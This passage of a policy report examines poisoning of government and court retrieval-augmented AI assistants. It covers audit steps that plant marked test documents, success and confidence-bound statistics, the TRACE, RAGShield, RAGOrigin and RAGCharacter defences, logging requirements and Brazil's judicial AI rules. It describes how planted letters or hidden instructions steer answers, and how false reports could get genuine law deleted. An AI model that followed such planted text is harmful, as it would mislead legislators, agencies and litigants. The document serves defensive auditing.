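### Genuine documents that are no longer the law

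A signature remains valid after a government repeals the law it covers. The state acts on electronic legal material don't guarantee that authenticated material is still in force. Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 111* (2025), for example, covers legal material "whether or not in effect", which is sensible because courts often need the law as it stood on an earlier date. But an assistant that treats "authenticated" as "current" could confidently report a limit that lapsed years ago, so it also needs the record of effective dates required for ranking sources by legal authority.

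A statement from a genuine source can still be false. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* was a real federal court document, and a digital signature on it would also have covered the invented Varghese case in its appendix. A provenance check would have confirmed the glyphosate review's journal, date and named authors without revealing Monsanto's part in it.

### Outsiders' words at official addresses

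Government websites publish many documents the government didn't write. Regulations.gov hosts public comments, court websites host briefs, and GPO publishes transcripts of congressional hearings with the witnesses' written statements. Suppose a lobbyist for wind farm developers testifies that 50 decibels near homes is harmless. GPO would publish the hearing on a federal website as a PDF signed by the Superintendent of Documents. The signature would be valid, since the PDF is the official record of what the lobbyist said.

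A system that ranks sources by web address or signer would give that paragraph the same weight as a statute. RAGShield does better by distinguishing public comments from agency publications, but it assigns one trust level to each document and applies it to every passage. In a hearing transcript, the senators' questions, the agency's evidence and the lobbyist's statement would all get the same level. To separate them, the system has to record who is speaking in each passage. The same applies to a court decision that quotes a party's argument before rejecting it.

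### What approved lists leave out

Like blocking Reddit, a strict list of official sources does little harm when the question is the current noise limit, but other questions depend on sources the list leaves out. If a legislator asks whether the agency enforces its noise limit, the best evidence may be residents' own measurements, unanswered complaints and local newspaper reports. An assistant limited to the list would give mainly the agency's account of its own performance. That answer would be slanted even though nobody had planted anything, and it would be least useful to a legislature, which is supposed to check what agencies tell it.

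RAGShield's trust levels show how easily this can happen. It gives GAO's audit reports 0.6, which is too low for legal and medical questions. It gives records released under freedom of information law 0.3, the same as public comments, although the government often wrote those records itself. Journalists and campaigners request such records to find out what an agency has not published.

A better list would vary with the question. The assistant could take the noise limit only from authenticated law, then search more widely for evidence on enforcement and show letters, news reports and agency statements under separate labels. A developer could still send twenty slanted letters, but the legislator would see that they were letters.

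Requiring everyone to sign their documents would be a poor substitute, because organised groups can comply more easily than individuals. The advertising firm behind the Hanover Institute could have signed all 124 of its reports, while a resident's handwritten log of turbine noise would have arrived unsigned.

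## Auditing a government retrieval system

An agency that has installed filters and signature checks still doesn't know how often a planted document would change its answers. The published tests used other document stores and other models, and most asked about general knowledge. The agency can find out by attacking a copy of its own system, in six steps:

1. List every way text can enter the system.
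2. Record who can write to each one.
3. Plant harmless, marked documents in a test copy.
4. Ask the same questions with and without those documents.
5. Measure how often the attacks succeed, how often the defences raise false alarms and how much accuracy they cost.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or the index changes.

### Finding the ways in

For the invented environmental agency, the first two steps might produce this list:

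| What enters the system | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Noise regulation | The official publisher |
| Agency guidance | 40 staff with editing rights |
| Letters and developers' reports | Anyone |
| Web search results | Anyone |
| Labels for source, date and trust level | Two database administrators |
| Ready-made embeddings | The software supplier |
| Saved answers and templates | Any analyst |

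The last three are easy to overlook because nobody thinks of them as documents, but each can change an answer.

Auditors should test the software as well as read the policy. They could send the agency a letter containing a made-up phrase and search for the phrase the next day. They could then ask staff to delete the letter and search again, since deleted text can remain in an index or a saved template.

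The store may also already contain poisoned documents. RAGShield, the defence that combines signatures with content checks, compares new documents with old ones that it assumes are clean. When Patil tested it with some of the old documents poisoned, attacks still failed at 2% poisoned, but 5.7% succeeded at 5% poisoned and about 13% at 10% to 20% poisoned. The checks may have stopped helping altogether by then, since attacks on a system with no defence succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time in the main test. Patil, however, takes the fact that the success rate levelled off at 13% as a sign that some of the checks kept working. The figures are rough, since the margins of error imply only about 70 questions at each level.

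### Planting test documents

Auditors should plant test documents in a copy of the system that no official uses for real work. The copy needs the same document store, retriever and model settings. Some of the planted documents should give a false answer to a real question, such as a letter that puts the noise limit for turbines near homes at 50 decibels. Others should describe something invented, such as a noise rule for a type of turbine that doesn't exist. If the invented rule turns up in an answer, it must have come from the planted document.

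Every planted passage needs its own mark, because the system may retrieve a passage without the warning on the document's first page. The mark should look like an ordinary reference number, since a model may ignore a passage labeled "test document", which would make the system seem safer than it is.

The auditors then ask each question twice, once with the planted document in the store and once without it. The table gives invented results for 200 questions.

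| | Correct answer with the planted document | False answer with the planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer without it | 168 | 24 |
| False answer without it | 2 | 6 |

With the planted document, the system gave the false answer to 30 questions, or 15%. Without it, the system gave that answer to eight, or 4%, so the document's net effect was 11 percentage points. Six of those eight questions also got the false answer with the document present, which suggests a different problem, perhaps an out-of-date guidance note. The other two did not, probably by chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Asking each question several times in both conditions would reduce that noise.

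Removing genuine sources can reveal slant in the same way. If the auditors remove all the developers' reports and the assistant's summary of the health research changes direction, the summary depended heavily on one interested group, even if every report was accurate.

The auditors should measure how much the defences worsen answers to ordinary questions by running the same questions with the filters on and off. Some questions should depend on recent amendments, form letters and official FAQ pages, because these are the genuine documents that filters are most likely to remove.

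A new model can change the results completely, as the gap between two commercial models in Jung and colleagues' tests showed. An agency that rents its model should therefore ask the supplier for notice of changes, and regularly rerun a fixed set of questions in case the supplier fails to give notice.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose none of 200 attacks succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

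p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 trials this gives 1.5%. Methods that also calculate a lower limit give slightly higher figures, 1.8% for the exact method and 1.9% for the Wilson method, which Patil used for RAGShield's results of zero.

| Trials with no successful attack | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single success in 299 trials raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and the auditors would need 473 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it below 1%.

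These limits hold only if the attack would have worked in every trial without the defence. In Patil's test, the outsider attack failed on 174 of the 200 questions even with no defence, so those questions provide little evidence of how well RAGShield works. With no successes on the other 26, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 11%, not 1.9%. Auditors should first run the attack without defences, then count only the questions on which it works.

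Asking one question 200 times doesn't help either, because it shows only how much the answer to that question varies.

A random sample has another weakness, which more trials won't cure. If r(q) is the chance that an attack succeeds on question q, a random sample from a set of questions Q estimates the average:

(1/|Q|) Σ r(q)

An attacker who can choose the question can succeed at the highest rate r(q) in the set, rather than the average. Suppose planted text would work on 1% of the questions that officials ask, all of them about disputes over individual wind farms. A random sample of 200 questions has a 13% chance of including none of these. Even if it includes two, the audit will report a success rate of 1%, while a developer who cares about one of those disputes would succeed almost every time.

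Auditors can sort questions into groups, such as current law, local disputes and health evidence, and report the worst group separately. Each group then needs a large enough sample. If 200 questions are split equally among four groups and no attack succeeds in one of them, the upper limit on that group's attack success rate is still 5.8%. The agency could also give a few testers a week to pick the questions whose answers they think they can corrupt, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

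### False alarms

Nearly all the questions officials ask will involve no attack, so even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, a detector called TRACE. It calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages affects the model's likelihood of continuing with "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential phrase recurs in several passages and a second check with that phrase finds the same pattern.

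At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If an agency handles 10,000 questions a month and attackers have poisoned the sources for ten of them, TRACE would raise about nine correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so staff would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

False alarms were more common when genuine documents agreed. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, TRACE raised an alarm 39% of the time, usually flagging the correct answer as the suspicious phrase. The test was small, but legal sources normally agree. For example, the noise regulation, the agency's guidance and past decisions should all give 40 decibels.

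TRACE would probably also miss a lone planted document, because at this setting a phrase must recur in at least four of the five passages. And it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide. An agency testing any detector should try it on the agency's own clean questions before looking at how many attacks it catches.

### What to keep for a later inquiry

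An audit estimates risk in advance, but an inquiry into one bad answer needs records from the day the system gave it. By the time anyone complains, the web page may have changed, staff may have rebuilt the index and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The agency should keep:

- the question, the time and any searches the system wrote
- the full text of every passage that reached the model, with its source, version and hash
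- the standing instruction and the exact block of text the model received
- the versions and settings of the model, retriever and index
- the answer, with its citations and any warnings
- the final memo or decision, which shows how much of the answer the official used

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) records much the same material for its tracing tool, including each passage's position in the block of text, so that an investigator can rerun the question with one passage hidden.

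The agency has to keep the text itself, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't restore a deleted web page. Patil allows about one kilobyte of log per question, which is enough for identifiers and hashes but not for passages. Twenty passages of 300 words take up roughly 40 kilobytes. At 10,000 questions a month, that is about 400 megabytes, which is trivial for a government agency. Protecting confidential material in the log will cost more than storing the log.

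The log should also list the passages that ranked just too low to be passed to the model. If planted text pushed the noise regulation from third place to eighth, the ranking would still include the regulation, even though the answer would contain no trace of it.

Records also help an agency defend its decisions. At a panel that Government Executive reported on, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said that a court reviewing a rule looks for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision. She warned that an agency may struggle to show that connection if nobody knows what steps its AI took. A log of retrieved passages shows what evidence the model had, though not how it reasoned.

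Patil maps the parts of RAGShield to 15 controls in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. The controls include event logging, review of flagged answers and fresh approval for any changed document. The mapping could help an agency include retrieval in its existing security reviews. But it exists only as a design, and it doesn't show that RAGShield's features work.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

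*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool that starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, then gives the model one small batch at a time to see which batches reproduce the wrong answer. It stops once enough batches produce other answers, so it avoids examining millions of irrelevant texts.

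RAGOrigin then scores each remaining text u on three measures: how close its embedding is to the question's (ES), how closely its content relates to the question (SC) and how strongly it pushes a model toward the wrong answer (GC). After putting the three on a common scale, it averages them:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

Finally, it sorts the texts into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

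The researchers tested it on nine attacks and five collections, with five planted texts per question. It wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. After they removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost less than a tenth of a cent. The results held when the researchers reworded the question, when they combined three collections into a store of 16.7 million texts, and when an attacker who knew the method added harmless text to each planted document.

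These results are excellent, but they cover only cases in which poisoning had caused the answer. The last step always puts some texts in the higher-scoring group, so it can't by itself show that poisoning occurred. If the model made a mistake on its own, an investigator could blame a genuine document.

RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a developer reports the correct answer, 40 decibels, as wrong. The tool would look for the texts that produced that answer and could flag the noise regulation. If staff deleted flagged texts automatically, the developer could remove the regulation from the system without planting anything. A person should check the reported answer against the law before anyone deletes a document.

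A more common problem may be that nobody reports the poisoned answer, because a well-crafted one looks normal. Tracing begins only after someone notices an error.

RAGOrigin identifies whole passages, but the false words may be one sentence in an otherwise useful report. Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact words. It hides one retrieved passage at a time and runs the query again. It then repeats the test within the passage that affects the answer most, first on sentences and then on shorter phrases. In the wind turbine case, hiding eight words in a consultant's report might change the answer from 50 decibels to 40.

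The researchers tried five attacks on six models and scored the tool from 0 to 1, where 1 means it marked exactly the planted words. Depending on the attack, the average score across the models was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO.

However, these scores apply to a separate result, which the tool gets by looking for the answer's words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them. They don't measure the procedure of hiding text and asking again. This search works well when only planted text contains the false answer. It could fail on a regulation that mentions its old limit, because a genuine sentence about "the former limit of 50 decibels" contains the same words as the forgery.

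When several documents agree, hiding one may not change the answer. This could happen if five letters all give 50 decibels, and by default the tool stops after three rounds of hiding text.

RAGCharacter also works only on answers whose wording matches a retrieved passage. It has no text to match if the attack made the model refuse to answer, leave out the regulation or slant a summary in its own words. GPT-5 mini, one of the six models, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time under attack, so the results for that model rest on few cases. To detect slant and omission, investigators would have to compare answers with and without each group of sources, as in the audit.

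### What Brazil requires of its courts

Brazil has detailed audit rules for AI in courts and also has most of the known cases of hidden instructions in filings. The National Justice Council (CNJ)'s *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk systems. CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists the high-risk uses, which include helping a judge assess the value of evidence in a contested case. A tool that weighs the parties' documents would therefore fall under the stricter rules.

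Before using a high-risk system, a court must record the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind the results. Where technically possible, the system must also keep automatic logs that the court can use to check the system's accuracy and robustness and detect malicious use. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders have a right to see the audit reports. The auditors don't need unrestricted access to the source code, which makes it easier to audit commercial products.

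The articles on risk, governance and logging don't mention poisoned documents. The references to robustness and malicious use imply that auditors should consider this threat, but a court could probably satisfy the text without planting a test document. The resolution also calls for secure, traceable and preferably governmental data, but that rule covers data for developing and improving AI and doesn't clearly extend to documents that a finished system looks up. The council's technical note of June 2026 deals specifically with hidden instructions.

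Under the resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention this in the text, but the court's system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Automatic recording is a sensible minimum because it doesn't depend on the judge's memory. But the resolution doesn't specify that the record must include the retrieved passages or the model's version, and a record showing only that the judge used AI on a certain day would not be enough to trace a false noise limit.

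According to the article on the Parauapebas case in CONPEDI's proceedings, when someone finds a hidden instruction, Brazil has no national procedure for preserving the files, freezing the software version, rerunning the system under controlled conditions or letting both sides challenge the technical findings, so each judge has to improvise. The article adds that the parties usually don't know which AI system a court uses, at what stage or with what data.

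### Disclosure and the secrecy of deliberation

A party can't object to a planted document without knowing that the judge's assistant read it, which is a strong argument for disclosing the assistant's sources. If the tribunal disclosed that its assistant had relied on a web page giving a limit of 50 decibels, the residents' lawyer could point to the regulation within minutes.

The objection to a full log is that it would expose the judge's thinking before the decision was final. A judge may ask for the best argument against a view he is inclined to take, or have the tool draft two opposite outcomes to see which is more convincing. If the parties could read those requests, the losing side would search them for signs of bias, and judges might stop testing their own views or switch to tools that keep no log. Courts protect draft opinions and conversations with law clerks for similar reasons.

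The court could avoid most of this conflict by giving the parties a list of the outside documents that reached the model, ideally before the decision, and keeping the questions, drafts and answers under seal. Courts already expect judges to base their findings on material that the parties have had a chance to contest, so the list would extend a familiar principle. It might still reveal that the judge was researching a particular point, but that would intrude less on the judge's deliberation than publishing the drafts.

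A sealed log is useful only if outsiders can trust that nobody has changed it. When the judge signs the decision, the court could add a long random number to the log, compute a hash of the whole file and deposit the hash with another institution. Nobody could learn the log's contents from the hash. If an appeal court later ordered an inquiry, an independent examiner could open the log, check it against the hash and report only whether a poisoned document had affected the result.

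Agencies can usually disclose more than courts, but they also have to consider what an attacker could learn. The full results of an audit would identify the questions on which planted text works best. An agency could immediately publish its method, the number of trials and the success rate for each group of questions, but withhold the individual questions until it has fixed the weaknesses.
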